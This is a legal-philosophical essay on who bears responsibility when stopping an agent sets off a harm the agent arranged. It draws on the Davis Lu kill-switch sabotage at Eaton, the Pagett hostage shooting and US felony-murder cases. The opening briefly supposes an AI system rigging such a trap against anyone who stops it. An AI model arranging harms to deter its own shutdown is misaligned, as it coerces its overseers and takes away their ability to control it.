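# Who Is to Blame When Stopping an Agent Sets Off a Harm It Arranged

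## What does it mean to be responsible when stopping an agent causes the harm?

Sometimes an agent sets things up so that anyone who stops it will cause harm. A hostage-taker does this when he promises to shoot if the police come in, and so does a commander who stations his troops among civilians. A programmer can do it with a few lines of code, and an AI system with access to the right computers could in principle do the same. Lawyers and moral philosophers disagree about who is responsible for the harm if someone stops the agent. The *arranger* is whoever set things up, usually the agent itself. The *stopper* is the person who stops the agent, and a *pre-arranged harm* is a harm the arranger sets up to follow if that happens.

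Davis Lu arranged such a harm on his employer's network. He had worked since 2007 as a software developer for Eaton, a power management company. After a 2018 reorganisation reduced his duties and his access to the company's systems, he began to sabotage them. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, described several pieces of code that he had in place by 4 August 2019. Some were "infinite loops", which kept starting new tasks on a server without ending the old ones until the server crashed or hung. Another program would lock out every user if Eaton disabled Lu's account in its directory, the central list of who may log in. Lu named the program IsDLEnabledinAD, short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". Eaton disabled the account on 9 September 2019, and the program locked out thousands of users around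 the world.

Lu's program shut everyone else out when the network's owner cut him off. Prosecutors called it a "kill switch", which is a little confusing because the term usually means a control that an owner uses to shut a machine down.

The official accounts differ on what Eaton did that day. The Justice Department's release on the conviction, *Texas Man Convicted of Sabotaging his Employer's Computer Systems and Deleting Data*, dates Lu's "termination" to 9 September. *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio, also says the company terminated him. The department's own sentencing release says Eaton placed him on leave and asked for his laptop. Leave seems more likely, since all these releases also say Eaton employed Lu until October 2019. The program would have reacted the same way to either,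 because its trigger was the state of the account.

A federal jury in Cleveland convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, a federal category that includes most computers connected to the internet. In July the court refused him a new trial. He had complained that prosecutors "ambushed" him with evidence, but the judge ruled that the evidence was not material, as Salvatore reported in *Coder Who Claimed Evidence 'Ambush' Can't Get New Trial* (2025). On 21 August Judge Pamela Barker sentenced him to four years in prison and three of supervised release. His lawyer had said in March that he planned to appeal, according to Greig in *Chinese national who sabotaged Ohio company's systems handed four-year jail stint*. In August the lawyer told The New York Times that Lu still maintained his innocence and was "weighing his appeal options", according to Security Boulevard's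 *Developer Sentenced to Four Years for Sabotaging Employer's Systems* (2025). Even if a higher court overturned the verdict, the facts prosecutors proved to the jury would still make a good test case.

### Four questions about one lockout

"Who was responsible for the lockout?" can mean at least four things, and the answers differ: who caused it, who deserves blame, who is legally answerable, and who has to put it right or explain it.

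A *but-for cause* is something without which the harm would not have happened, had everything else stayed the same. Lu and Eaton were both but-for causes of the lockout. Without Lu's program, disabling his account would have had no more effect than closing any other. If Eaton had not disabled the account, everyone would have logged in on 9 September. The lockout needed both the program and the disabled account, and neither would have produced any part of it alone, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two caused more of it.

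The test also rules out very little. Eaton's decision to hire Lu in 2007 passes it, and so does the 2018 reorganisation, if prosecutors were right about what set him off. Everybody leaves a company eventually, and a program that checked only the account would have locked users out after a friendly retirement just as it did after a forced departure. Lu had therefore made a lockout certain unless somebody found the code first, and Eaton's act determined when it happened.

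*Blameworthiness* means being open to moral criticism for an outcome, which requires more than having caused it. The person must have acted badly in a way that bears on the harm, such as by intending it or carelessly missing what they should have seen. Prosecutors say Lu intended it. He wrote the trigger and named it after himself, and his search history showed that he had researched how to hide processes and delete files rapidly, which the Justice Department took as a sign that he meant to obstruct his colleagues' repairs. In the Ohio prosecutors' sentencing release, the FBI agent in charge called him "intent on inflicting widescale damage to his employer with reckless disregard". Intent and recklessness are different states of mind in criminal law, but the phrase fits what Lu did if it means that he intended to harm Eaton and was indifferent to the thousands of people who needed to log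 in.

At Eaton, by contrast, nobody understood at first what was happening, according to Belanger's *Developer gets 4 years for activating network "kill switch"* (2025). Investigators at the company traced the infinite loops to a computer running under Lu's user ID, and from there to a server that only Lu could access, which held the rest of the malicious code.

Eaton was a but-for cause of the lockout, but it is hard to find anything it did wrong in causing it. When a developer with privileged access goes on leave or loses his job, a careful company closes his account, partly to prevent sabotage. A critic might say that Eaton's internal controls were risky, because malicious code had been crashing its systems for weeks before 9 September and one developer had sole access to a server. That criticism may be fair, but it does not mean Eaton was wrong to disable the account.

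*Liability* means being legally answerable for a harm, by punishment or by paying for it. Lu was criminally liable and faced up to ten years in prison, while prosecutors treated Eaton as the victim throughout. Liability often follows blame, but not always. A manufacturer may owe damages for a defective product even if it took every reasonable care, and plenty of cruel behaviour breaks no law. If the lockout had made Eaton miss a delivery, the customer might have had a good claim under the contract even though Eaton didn't know about the code.

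The remaining responsibilities are repair and explanation. Eaton put its losses at more than $360,000 and needed over a year to remove Lu's code from its systems, Security Boulevard reported. The Ohio prosecutors' release left restitution, the money an offender pays back to a victim, for a later date. So Eaton did the repairs, and how much Lu would have to repay was still undecided. The duty to explain is separate and tends to come earlier. People who could not log in would have turned to Eaton's technical staff, who had access to the systems and might have been able to find out what had happened. The staff owed those users an honest account even though they had done nothing wrong. Someone who is blameless for stopping an agent becomes at fault if he dismisses questions about what happened or hides his part in it.

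### Sharing blame without splitting it

Holding the stopper responsible does not necessarily make the arranger less responsible. Civil courts, however, sometimes use *divided* responsibility, in which the parties' shares add up to 100 per cent, so a higher share for one means a lower share for the other. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes a jury that found the driver in a fatal crash, George McGee, 67 per cent responsible and Tesla, the carmaker, 33 per cent. The judgment required Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages (an award meant to punish), though the law school's commentator warned that the verdict might not survive an appeal.

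The jury had a practical reason to divide responsibility. When a court awards compensation, the loss is fixed and someone must decide how much of it each party pays. Even then, the division often governs only what the wrongdoers owe each other. Where joint and several liability applies, the victim may collect the entire compensation from either wrongdoer and leave the two of them to settle their shares.

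Unlike a sum of money, blame can be *shared* without being divided, so two people can each be fully responsible for one harm. Imagine a colleague of Lu's who knew about the program, had his own grudge against Eaton, and disabled Lu's account so that the network would go down. The colleague would be fully to blame for the lockout because he foresaw it and wanted it. Lu would be as much to blame as he was in the real case, because his code, his purpose and the result would be the same. Similarly, when two people carry out a robbery together, a criminal court can convict each of them of the whole robbery.

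Two things follow. Showing that the arranger is fully to blame does not clear the stopper, whose conduct needs a judgement of its own. And showing that the stopper behaved badly gives the arranger no discount. An arranger who warns that the consequences "will be on your head" is assuming that blame moves from one person to the other, when the most that he could show is that there is now more of it. (Courts do hold in some cases that a later person's act takes over from an earlier one and ends the earlier person's legal responsibility for the result. That is a rule about liability, and it has conditions.)

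### When may somebody set off a harm?

Eaton's case is easy because the company did not know about the trap. If its engineers had found the program on 8 September, the day before they disabled the account, they would have needed to justify going ahead. People who argue about such justifications rely on three ideas.

*Necessity* here means that the stopper had no less harmful way of achieving the same end. With a day's warning, Eaton would have had several. Its engineers could have deleted the program. They could probably also have left Lu's account enabled but removed all its permissions, since only disabling the account triggered the program. Disabling the account and letting the lockout happen would then have failed the test. Necessity depends on what the stopper knows and how much time there is, so a remedy that nobody at Eaton had reason to think of does not count as available.

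*Proportionality* requires that the harm to bystanders not be excessive relative to the good the stopper achieves, which includes preventing any further damage by the agent. Lu was already crashing servers, and locking office staff out for a few hours seems acceptable if it gets such a person off the network. If the same code ran in a hospital and the lockout cut doctors off from their patients' drug records, the harm might well be excessive.

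Someone who stops an agent has to choose the least harmful way of doing it and keep the harm proportionate. If even the least harmful way would do far too much harm, they ought to wait or give up. A minor harm can be proportionate and still be inexcusable if five minutes' work would have avoided it.

A *privileged act* is one that would ordinarily be a legal wrong but that the law permits in the circumstances. The standard example is a police officer using reasonable force to make a lawful arrest. A privileged act is not a legal wrong at all, whereas an excused act, such as one done under a terrible threat, may be wrong but go unpunished. Eaton did not need a privilege to disable an account on its own network, because it had an ordinary right to do so. Someone who acts with a privilege may still have to pay for the damage. Under American law, for example, a captain may keep his ship tied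 to a stranger's dock through a storm if that is the only way to save the ship, but the ship's owner must pay for damage to the dock.

### What varies from case to case

Most of the disputed cases differ from Lu's in at least one of four ways, and much of the disagreement about them arises because people apply a conclusion about one kind of case to another without noticing the difference.

The most obvious factor is what the stopper knew. Eaton knew nothing, while the police outside a bank generally know that the man inside has hostages, because he has told them. Many cases fall in between. Some malicious software, for instance, damages a machine when its owner tries to remove it, so an engineer may have reason to be cautious in general without knowing of any particular trap.

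Cases also differ in whether the arranger still had to make a *later choice*, meaning a decision between being refused or stopped and the harm occurring. Lu's program was an *automatic mechanism* that required no further decision from anyone once Eaton disabled the account. In *United States v. Ibrahimshah Shahulhameed* (2015), an opinion by the federal appeals judge Danny Boggs, by contrast, a Toyota contractor lost his job, and a few hours later an attack from his laptop and user account disabled several of the company's servers. Lu also did some damage by hand on the day of the lockout, when he had to give up his laptop. He deleted encrypted data and, according to the Ohio prosecutors, ran a command that put the data beyond recovery by forensic software. Unlike the lockout, these deletions required him to act that day.

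It also matters who was hurt. Much of the loss in Lu's case fell on Eaton, which was also the stopper, and a stopper who knowingly brings a loss only on himself wrongs nobody else. The harm to the users is harder to justify, because they had no quarrel with Lu and no say in what Eaton did with his account. If the people harmed are uninvolved, and they face death or injury rather than a lost day's work, the stopper needs a much better reason for going ahead.

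Finally, blame depends partly on whether the stop was justified. On either version of events, Eaton was dealing with a developer who had been sabotaging its network for about a year, though the Justice Department gave no reason in its releases for the decision of 9 September. Suppose instead that Eaton had dismissed an honest employee for reporting a safety problem. Eaton would deserve blame for the dismissal, but not necessarily for a lockout it had no means of foreseeing. The lack of justification matters much more when the stopper knows what the stop will set off, because he is then exposing other people to harm in order to do something he should not be doing at all.

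## Does the stopper's act break the causal link between the arranger and the harm?

Lawyers say that a later act breaks the chain of causation if it ends an earlier person's legal responsibility, and they call such an act a *novus actus interveniens* (Latin for "new intervening act"). The rule seems to favour arrangers, because the stopper acts after the arranger has set up the harm. The English Court of Appeal faced this problem in the case of a gunman who held a pregnant girl in front of him while he shot at the police.

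### How a later act takes over

The court first asks whether the accused was a but-for cause of the harm and whether his contribution was more than trivial. It need not have been the main or only cause. Cherkassky (2008) recounts in *Kennedy and Unlawful Act Manslaughter* that Lord Justice Robert Goff, in the gunman's case, said a significant contribution is enough. Most arrangers meet this test easily. The court then asks whether someone else's later act should replace the accused's act as the legal cause.

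The usual test comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under their formula, the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" of a second person normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility if the second person is not acting in concert with the first and intends "to exploit the situation created by the first" (quoted in du Bois-Pedain, *Novus Actus and Beyond*, 2021). People often leave out the last condition, but it matters here because most stoppers are not exploiting anything. A police officer who shoots at a kidnapper, for example, would prefer that there were no hostage.

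The rule is most convincing when the second person turns up by chance. The English criminal lawyer Glanville Williams imagined a man who attacks his victim and leaves him for dead, after which someone else finds the victim alive and kills him. Williams said that only the second attacker is responsible for the killing, even if the first realised that somebody would probably finish the job. The first could still go to prison for attempted murder. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, uses a similar example, in which a man leaves his victim unconscious in a dangerous part of town and a member of a rival gang shoots him. Simester adds that a civil court would typically make the first attacker pay damages for the death, so even in law the break is not complete.

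If the later act was not free, deliberate and informed, the earlier person usually remains responsible unless the later act was extraordinary. In *R v Jordan* (1956), the victim's stab wound had largely healed when hospital staff gave him a drug he was known not to tolerate, along with far too much fluid. The doctors meant no harm, but their mistake was so bad and so unrelated to the wound that the court treated it as the cause of death, and the attacker was not liable for it.

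Williams summed up the basic idea by saying that responsibility rests with "the final wielder of human autonomy in the matter", together with any accomplices. Courts would reach absurd results if they applied that phrase without qualification, because the stopper is often the last human to act before the harm, as Davis Lu's employer was when it disabled his account. An arranger could then escape responsibility by making sure somebody else acted last, and anyone planning to hurt people would have a reason to build a trap instead of harming them directly.

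### Why most stoppers are not "free"

Hart and Honoré avoid this result by using "free" and "voluntary" in a demanding sense. On their account, a person can have full control of his body and know exactly what he is doing without acting freely. For example, they count acts of self-preservation, acts in defence of other people, and acts that the law requires as less than fully voluntary. Ignorance has a similar effect. A nurse who injects a patient with poison because a poisoner has switched the bottles acts deliberately, but she believes she is injecting medicine.

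In all of these cases the earlier person has put the later one under pressure or misled him. Williams made the same exception, saying that the later person's act breaks the causal link only if he is not "acting under intimidation or other pressure or stress resulting from the defendant's conduct". In 2007 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, listed exceptions for the young and others who are not fully responsible for their actions, and for duress, necessity, deception and mistake.

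These lists cover most stoppers. Some do not know about the arrangement, so they are acting under a mistake. The others are usually trying to protect themselves or somebody else, or have a job that requires them to step in. Under the rule, these stoppers' acts do not break the causal link, so the harm is still attributed to the arranger.

The exception for legal duty is narrow. A duty seems to help keep the arranger responsible only when the arranger created the emergency that called for it. In *R v Latif* (1996), a customs officer acting on orders brought a supplier's heroin into Britain so that the supplier could be prosecuted. The House of Lords held that the officer's act broke the causal chain, so the supplier had not himself imported the drugs. He was still guilty, because the offence charged also covered what he had done earlier. The supplier had not put the officer in danger or forced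 him to act.

### The hostage on the stairs

On the night of 11 June 1980, David Pagett, who was 31, took his brother's shotgun and went to look for Gail Kinchen. She was 16 and six months pregnant by him, and had left him to live with her mother and stepfather in Birmingham. The Court of Appeal's *R v Pagett* (1983) records that he shot the stepfather in the thigh as the man fled over a garden fence, then forced the mother to take him to the flat where Gail was visiting a friend. He drove off with both of them, hitting Gail repeatedly. When a police car found them, he threatened to kill Gail and her mother and then shoot the officers. The mother got away, and Pagett took Gail to his own flat on the first floor of a small block.

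Armed police surrounded the building and told Pagett to surrender. He refused, fired at their cars, brought Gail out on to a balcony, and threatened to kill her unless the police left. Two officers, Detective Sergeant Sartain and Detective Constable Richards, stood on the landing outside his door. When it opened, they saw the shape of a woman, with Pagett's arm round her neck and his gun pointing at them. They warned him several times that they were armed. He came forward, pushing Gail in front of him, and they retreated to the top landing, where it was too dark to see much.

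A figure started up the stairs towards the officers. Richards shouted at Pagett to stand still, and Pagett fired. The officers fired six shots back, by instinct and without taking particular aim. Pagett fired again and they fired three more. Gail shouted that they had shot her. Neither Pagett nor the officers were hurt, but three bullets had hit Gail, and she died in hospital more than a fortnight later. (The news agency report, NZPA's *Girl shot by police dies*, put the number at four.) The court thought Pagett had plainly been using her as a shield on the stairs, although the officers could not see this.

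The jury acquitted him of murder and convicted him of manslaughter, according to the case note *Pagett, Regina v*. It also found him guilty of kidnapping both women, of three attempted murders and of possessing a firearm with intent to endanger life. He received 12 years on each count, to run at the same time. He appealed against the manslaughter conviction, arguing that the police had killed Gail, which was literally true.

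The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction for two reasons, both listed in PastPaperHero's student summary, *r v pagett 1983 76 cr app r 279*. First, a reasonable act of self-preservation, such as self-defence, does not break the causal chain if the accused's own act brought it about, and Pagett had shot at the officers before they shot at him. Second, an act done in carrying out a legal duty does not break the chain if the accused's conduct called for it, and the officers were there to stop a dangerous man. Goff described a *novus actus* as an act "so independent of the act of the accused" that the law should regard it as the cause of death, whereas the officers' shots were a direct response to Pagett's.

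The court could perhaps have added a third reason, that Sartain and Richards did not know where Gail was standing when they fired, but it would have been weaker. They could not see her, but they had known for some time that Pagett had a hostage and had just watched him push her out of the door ahead of him, so they had every reason to think she was close to him.

### What the mother's claim established

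Gail's mother later sued the police and won. Pullman (1990), in *Case of preganant teen killed by police*, a local radio report from that December, said that a High Court judge had blamed the police and awarded the mother £8,000. Du Bois-Pedain describes the police as liable for negligently killing the human shield. So English law holds that Pagett was guilty of killing Gail and that the police were also at fault for her death.

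Although the two decisions look inconsistent, both can stand because the courts were deciding different questions. The criminal court was deciding whether Pagett could escape liability by pointing to the police, and the civil court was deciding whether the police had taken proper care of Gail. Similarly, negligent hospital treatment does not usually clear the person who put the patient in hospital, and the doctor may still be held responsible for it. Du Bois-Pedain thinks the two decisions are hard to reconcile with Hart and Honoré's formula. If the officer's shot was voluntary enough to be negligent, it is difficult to call it unfree.

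*Rigby and another v Chief Constable of Northamptonshire* (1985) suggests how police can be at fault when the danger comes from somebody else. Officers fired a gas canister into a gunsmith's shop to drive out a dangerous man, and the shop burned down. The judge accepted that necessity might be a defence to a claim for damage to property, but the police still had to pay because they had prepared negligently. The risk of fire was acceptable only if they had fire-fighting equipment there, and they had none. Police at a siege could be negligent in the same way, even if the officer who fired had no choice left by then.

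The other route depends on what the officer believed. In January 1998, police raided a flat in St Leonards in the early hours, and an officer shot dead James Ashley, who was naked and unarmed. Palmer and Steele, in *Police Shootings and the Role of Tort* (2008), explain that criminal law judges self-defence by the facts as the officer honestly believed them, even if the belief was unreasonable. In the Ashley family's case, the House of Lords confirmed that a mistaken belief must be both honest and reasonable to support self-defence in a civil claim. A stopper can therefore commit no crime and still owe damages for the same shot. Lord Scott explained that an unreasonable mistake may be a good reason not to punish someone, but it is not a good enough reason to set aside the victim's right not to be shot.

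### A syringe, a ventilator and a lethal injection

Pagett's defence would have been much stronger if the police had not been under pressure when they fired. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who had asked him for it. The man injected himself, then choked to death on his own vomit. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the man had made a voluntary and informed decision to inject.

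Commentators have found the Kennedy decision hard to reconcile with other cases. Cherkassky points out that it is entirely foreseeable that a user will inject himself, and that courts ask about foreseeability when a victim is hurt while fleeing an attacker. Du Bois-Pedain finds it strange to treat an addict reaching for heroin as a model of free choice. She also suggests the best explanation of the difference. In *R v Roberts* (1971), a woman jumped from a moving car because the driver was grabbing at her clothes, and he was liable for her injuries. He had put her in a position where she had to react somehow. Kennedy had not done this to the user, who could have left the syringe alone and been no worse off.

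Arrangers are much more like the driver in *Roberts* than like Kennedy. Pagett left the officers only options that nobody would take if they had a better one. They could shoot back, be shot, or let an armed man go wherever he liked with a girl he had threatened to kill.

In *R v Malcherek* (1981), the defendant had stabbed his wife, leaving her on a ventilator with irreversible brain damage. Her doctors concluded that she had no prospect of recovery and switched the ventilator off. Malcherek argued that this, rather than the stabbing, had killed her. The Court of Appeal rejected his argument because the injuries he had inflicted were still an operating cause of her death, and the doctors had only stopped delaying it.

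Simester explains such cases without asking whether the later act was free. If an injury someone inflicted is still physically contributing when the victim dies, the person who inflicted it is a direct cause, and no later act can change that. In *R v Smith* (1959), a soldier stabbed another with a bayonet. People carrying the victim to the medical station dropped him twice, and the medical officer gave him the wrong treatment, but he was still bleeding from the stab wound when he died, so Smith was guilty of murder whatever anyone else had done. This argument does not cover Pagett, because Gail died of police bullets. The court could connect her death to him only through the officers' decision to fire, so it had to address that decision.

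*R v Wallace* (2018) is harder than any of these. Wallace poured acid over her former partner while he slept, intending to disfigure him so badly that no one else would want him. After six months in an induced coma, he was in constant pain, had wounds that would not heal and depended entirely on nurses. When doctors ruled out any improvement, he moved to Belgium, his home country, and asked for euthanasia, which is lawful there under certain conditions. Belgian doctors confirmed that he met those conditions and gave him a lethal injection.

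The trial judge ruled that Wallace had no case to answer on the murder charge. The Court of Appeal disagreed, so the jury had to decide whether it had been reasonably foreseeable that her victim would take his own life because of his injuries. They did not convict her of murder. Juries in England give no reasons, but this one probably doubted causation, because it convicted her of an intentional attack, and intending to cause serious injury is enough intent for murder. The judge gave her a life sentence with a minimum of 12 years.

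The jury's doubts make sense under Hart and Honoré's formula, because the victim had thought about his decision for a long time, doctors had tested whether he was competent to make it, and the doctors who gave the injection had no obligation to do so. Du Bois-Pedain thinks the jury should still have found causation, and she relies on an account by the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Feinberg accepted that one person can cause another's voluntary act, and asked how strong a push the first person gave. If a small push was enough, the second person's own character explains most of what he did, and the act is mainly his. If it took an extreme push, the act belongs to the first person as well. Wallace's victim had held on through months of agony and treatment, and gave up only when there was nothing left to hope for. Du Bois-Pedain argues that the doctors provided a lawful medical service, and compares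 them to a doctor who performs an abortion for a woman made pregnant by rape. Nobody would say that the doctor's free decision to operate clears the rapist of responsibility for the abortion.

Feinberg's account fits the stopper better than the formula does. It allows a court to say that the officers in Pagett's case acted voluntarily, which they surely did, and that Pagett caused them to act. But it treats causing someone to act as a matter of degree, which makes it less predictable. Two juries might disagree about how strongly an arranger pushed a stopper to act, and a person deciding whether to intervene may want a clearer answer.

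Arrangers differ from Feinberg's clearest cases in one respect. He gave extra weight to the first person's having triggered the reaction on purpose, but many arrangers hope there will be no reaction, because they make the threat so that people will leave them alone. Pagett held Gail in front of him so that the police would not shoot. But he had deliberately made her death the consequence of resisting him, and then he opened fire, so his preference that the officers not shoot back does little to lessen his blame.

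### Three officers and one gunman

Suppose a gunman comes down a dark corridor with a hostage in front of him, and a police officer shoots at him and kills the hostage. Under the rule, whether the officer's shot breaks the causal link between the gunman and the death depends on which officer was there.

The first officer has just arrived, and nobody has told her that the gunman has a hostage. She means to shoot only him. Because her act is not informed, it does not break the causal link, and the gunman is responsible for the hostage's death. If she should have asked whether anyone was with him, her employer may also have to pay damages.

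The second officer can see the hostage. The gunman is firing into rooms as he passes them, and the officer, whose duty is to protect the people inside, shoots because he can find no other way to stop the gunman. His act is informed and deliberate, but it isn't free in Hart and Honoré's sense, and the gunman created the emergency that called for it, so the causal link between the gunman and the hostage's death is again unbroken. The officer might still have been wrong to shoot if he had a good chance of stopping the gunman without hitting her. But misjudging that chance in a few seconds, under pressure from the gunman, falls far short of making the killing his own.

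The third officer is safe behind a steel door, and so is everyone else in the building. She recognises the hostage as a woman she has hated for years, opens the door and shoots her, knowing that people will blame the crossfire. Her act is free, deliberate and informed, and she is exploiting a situation the gunman created. It is murder, and under the rule it ends the gunman's causal responsibility for the death. He would still be guilty of kidnapping and of any crimes he committed with the gun.

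The third officer was not really stopping the hostage-taker. She used him as cover for a killing of her own, like the second attacker in Williams's example. The result may still seem too generous to him, since he dragged the woman into that corridor and kept her there, but the rule settles only whether he is guilty of homicide. It is still reasonable to blame him for putting her where anyone with a gun and a grudge could shoot her, and a civil court might well order him to pay damages.

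Mixed motives are harder to handle. An officer might have to shoot to save his own life but also have a grudge against the hostage and be glad to see the hostage dead. The formula has no obvious place for his gladness. Feinberg's approach suggests asking whether an officer without the grudge would also have fired. If so, the pressure explains the shot and the gunman stays responsible for the death, whatever one thinks of the officer's character.

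### Is this really about causation?

The last officer's motive does not change the path of her bullet, so critics think the finding about causation really depends on a moral judgment. On their account, a court that approves of what the police did finds that the causal chain is unbroken, and then treats that finding as a reason for convicting the gunman. Simester quotes a version of this worry from another legal scholar, D.M. Clarke, who says that if causation depended on liability, it would be a tautology to say that someone should be liable for an injury because they caused it.

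Michael Moore, an American philosopher of law, has a more thorough objection. He holds that causation is a natural relation that weakens with distance and that moral rules cannot alter. Human choices have causes like everything else, so he sees no reason to think that a free choice starts a fresh chain. In his view, any legal excuse for the earlier person should rest on a rule about liability, not causation.

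The UK Supreme Court's decision in *R v Hughes* (2013) shows how far judges can take the habit. Hughes was driving carefully, but without a licence or insurance, when a car swerved across the road and hit his. The other driver, who was overtired and high on heroin, died. Hughes was charged with causing death by driving while unlicensed or uninsured. The court held that he had not caused the death, since there was nothing to criticise in the way he drove. Yet his car was one of the two that collided, even if it is easy to sympathise with the decision. Simester compares Hughes to Michael Massee, the actor who fired the badly prepared prop gun that killed Brandon Lee on a film set. Massee did nothing wrong, but he did cause Lee's death, and saying so does him no injustice. Likewise, one can say that Sartain and Richards killed Gail Kinchen without calling them criminals.

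Defenders of the doctrine mostly accept that it involves a moral judgement and deny that this is a fault. Du Bois-Pedain separates how a harm happened from who should answer for it. The second question is about responsibility from the start, and courts ask it to decide whether to hold someone liable. The facts still limit what courts can find. In *R v White* (1910), a man poisoned his mother's drink intending to kill her, but she died of a heart attack before the poison could take effect, so no court could find that he had caused her death.

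Simester takes a middle position. He agrees with Moore that causation has a physical core that does not depend on morality. But when one person's act leads to harm only through another person's act, the law needs a rule for when to connect the first act to the harm. He thinks the rule about free acts rests on the moral principle that nobody should have the power to deliberately make another person guilty of a crime. He uses this principle to explain why the man who left his victim unconscious does not become a killer when the gang member chooses to shoot. The same principle would also protect stoppers, because an arranger who tells the police that a death will be on their heads is claiming this power over them.

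The defenders seem to be right, but if attribution is a moral task, courts ought to give the moral reason openly, and "the officer's act was not voluntary" is a poor way of giving it. Du Bois-Pedain quotes the German scholar Carl-Friedrich Stuckenberg, who complains that calling a rescue "involuntary" merely because it was morally obligatory stretches the word too far. It would be more candid to say that Pagett was responsible for Gail's death because he forced her into the line of fire and then shot at people who were entitled to shoot back. The Court of Appeal's two reasons can be read this way. But then the causal finding cannot serve as separate evidence that the arranger is to blame, because it already depends on a judgement about who was entitled to do what.

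## When does American law convict the arranger of a killing by someone else?

The English court that heard David Pagett's appeal had to decide whether the officers' shots broke the causal link between him and Gail Kinchen's death. American courts have dealt with many similar killings, mostly in robberies where a victim or police officer shoots at a robber and kills someone. Prosecutors in these cases often began with the *felony murder* rule, under which anyone who kills during a dangerous felony such as robbery, even accidentally, is guilty of murder.

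Murder normally requires *malice aforethought*. Either an intention to kill or knowingly endangering life without caring about the danger is enough. Under the felony murder rule, the prosecutor has to prove neither, so a robber whose gun goes off by mistake and kills a cashier is a murderer. It is less clear whether the robber is a murderer if the cashier fires and kills a customer.

### Who has to fire the shot?

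Under the *agency* view, the felony murder rule covers only killings by the felon or an accomplice. Under the *proximate cause* view, it covers any death the felony foreseeably caused, even if someone else did the killing.

Pennsylvania's supreme court took the proximate cause view in *Commonwealth v. Almeida* (1949), holding robbers who had provoked gunfire guilty of first-degree murder although the fatal bullet came from a policeman. It narrowed that rule in *Commonwealth v. Redline* (1958), holding that surviving robbers were not guilty of murder when somebody resisting the crime killed an accomplice. From then until 1970, when the court abandoned *Almeida* altogether, a robber was guilty of murder if an officer's bullet killed a passer-by but not if it killed his accomplice.

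In *People v. Washington*, Chief Justice Traynor (1965) rejected that distinction for California because it made a robber's guilt depend on "the marksmanship of victims and policemen". One October night in 1962, Johnnie Carpenter was closing his petrol station when he heard someone shout "robbery" and took a revolver from his desk. James Ball came into the office and pointed a gun at him, and Carpenter fatally shot him. Carpenter then ran to the door and saw an unarmed man, James Washington, running from the vault with a bag of money. He shouted at Washington to stop, then shot him too. Washington survived, and a jury convicted him of robbery and of murdering Ball.

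The California Supreme Court adopted the agency view, upholding the robbery conviction and reversing the one for murder. The state's statute covered killings "committed in the perpetration" of a robbery, and Carpenter had killed Ball to stop one. Traynor also thought that the rule was meant to make felons take care not to kill by accident, and that punishing them for their victims' shots would not serve that purpose. A robber has little control over whether his victim shoots, so the extra penalty would fall on some robbers but not on others who had behaved the same way. Traynor quoted the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that hanging one thief in a thousand, chosen by lot, would be a better way to deter theft.

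He also gave the example of two men who rob a grocery and run off in opposite directions. The owner chases one and kills him. On the proximate cause view, the surviving robber is guilty of murder, even if neither man had a deadly weapon and the police had already arrested him when his partner died.

Justice Burke dissented. He complained that the majority was telling robbers they could wave guns in people's faces without fear of a murder conviction, as long as they didn't shoot first. In his view, an armed robber starts the gun battle by bringing the gun, and there was "no room in the law for sporting considerations" about whether the robber or the victim fired first. Burke had a point about who starts a gunfight, but his rule would have made every armed robber answerable for any death that followed from resistance, and Traynor had left open a narrower way to convict the most dangerous of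 them.

### Murder with someone else's gun

Traynor had remarked in *Washington* that robbers who start gun battles may be guilty of murder if their victims resist and kill. That December, in *People v. Gilbert* (1965), he turned the remark into a test. According to the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Lee* (2023), Gilbert was a bank robber who opened fire on the police, and an officer who fired back killed Gilbert's accomplice, Weaver. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict if the robbery was the proximate cause of Weaver's death. The California Supreme Court held that this instruction was wrong because the jury should have decided whether the officer shot Weaver in response to Gilbert's shooting or only to stop the robbery.

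The court said that if the officer was responding to Gilbert's shooting, the officer's shot was not an independent cause of the death but "a reasonable response to the dilemma thrust upon the victim or the policeman". Later courts used the term *provocative act murder* for cases in which the defendant's conduct provokes someone else into killing, but the offence is still ordinary murder.

An accomplice to a robbery can be tried for murder even if none of the robbers fires a shot. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1970), Daniels and Smith tried to rob a liquor store while Taylor, the alleged getaway driver, waited outside. PastPaperHero's *Taylor v. Superior Court*, a student brief, says that Daniels forced Jack West, one of the owners, to the floor and repeatedly threatened to kill, while Smith pointed a gun at West. Linda West drew a hidden pistol and killed Smith. The California Supreme Court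 agreed that Taylor could not be guilty of felony murder, but it allowed prosecutors to try him for murder because a jury could find that Daniels and Smith had acted with malice.

Suppose Doyle and Finch rob a pharmacy while Moss waits in the car. Doyle shows the pharmacist his gun and she hands over the cash. On the way out he sees a security guard crossing the car park and shoots at him. The guard fires back, misses Doyle and kills Finch. A California prosecutor has to prove four things to convict Doyle of murdering Finch.

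Doyle must first have done something likely to cause death. The California Supreme Court's *People v. Gonzalez* (2012) defines a provocative act as one that goes beyond what the crime itself requires and is dangerous because it will very probably draw a deadly response. The danger therefore depends on the other person's likely response as well as the defendant's own violence. In *People v. Caldwell* (1984), it was enough that a man got out of a car with a gun in his hand after a high-speed chase, though he did not point it at anybody. Doyle could argue that showing the pharmacist his gun was simply how he robbed her, but shooting at the guard did not help him take anything and was very likely to make an armed man shoot back.

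Murder also requires malice. Doyle had it if he meant to kill the guard, or if he knew that shooting at him put lives in danger and did it anyway. It doesn't matter that he wanted Finch alive.

The guard must also have killed in reasonable response to what Doyle did. If the guard had opened fire merely because he saw two men running with a bag, he would have been reacting to the robbery, and the prosecutor would face the same problem as in *Washington*.

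Finally, Doyle's act must be the proximate cause of Finch's death. The death must be a natural and probable consequence of the shot at the guard, and that shot must be a substantial factor in causing it. People who shoot back in a car park often miss, so this should not be hard to prove. The result would be the same if the guard's bullet had killed a customer.

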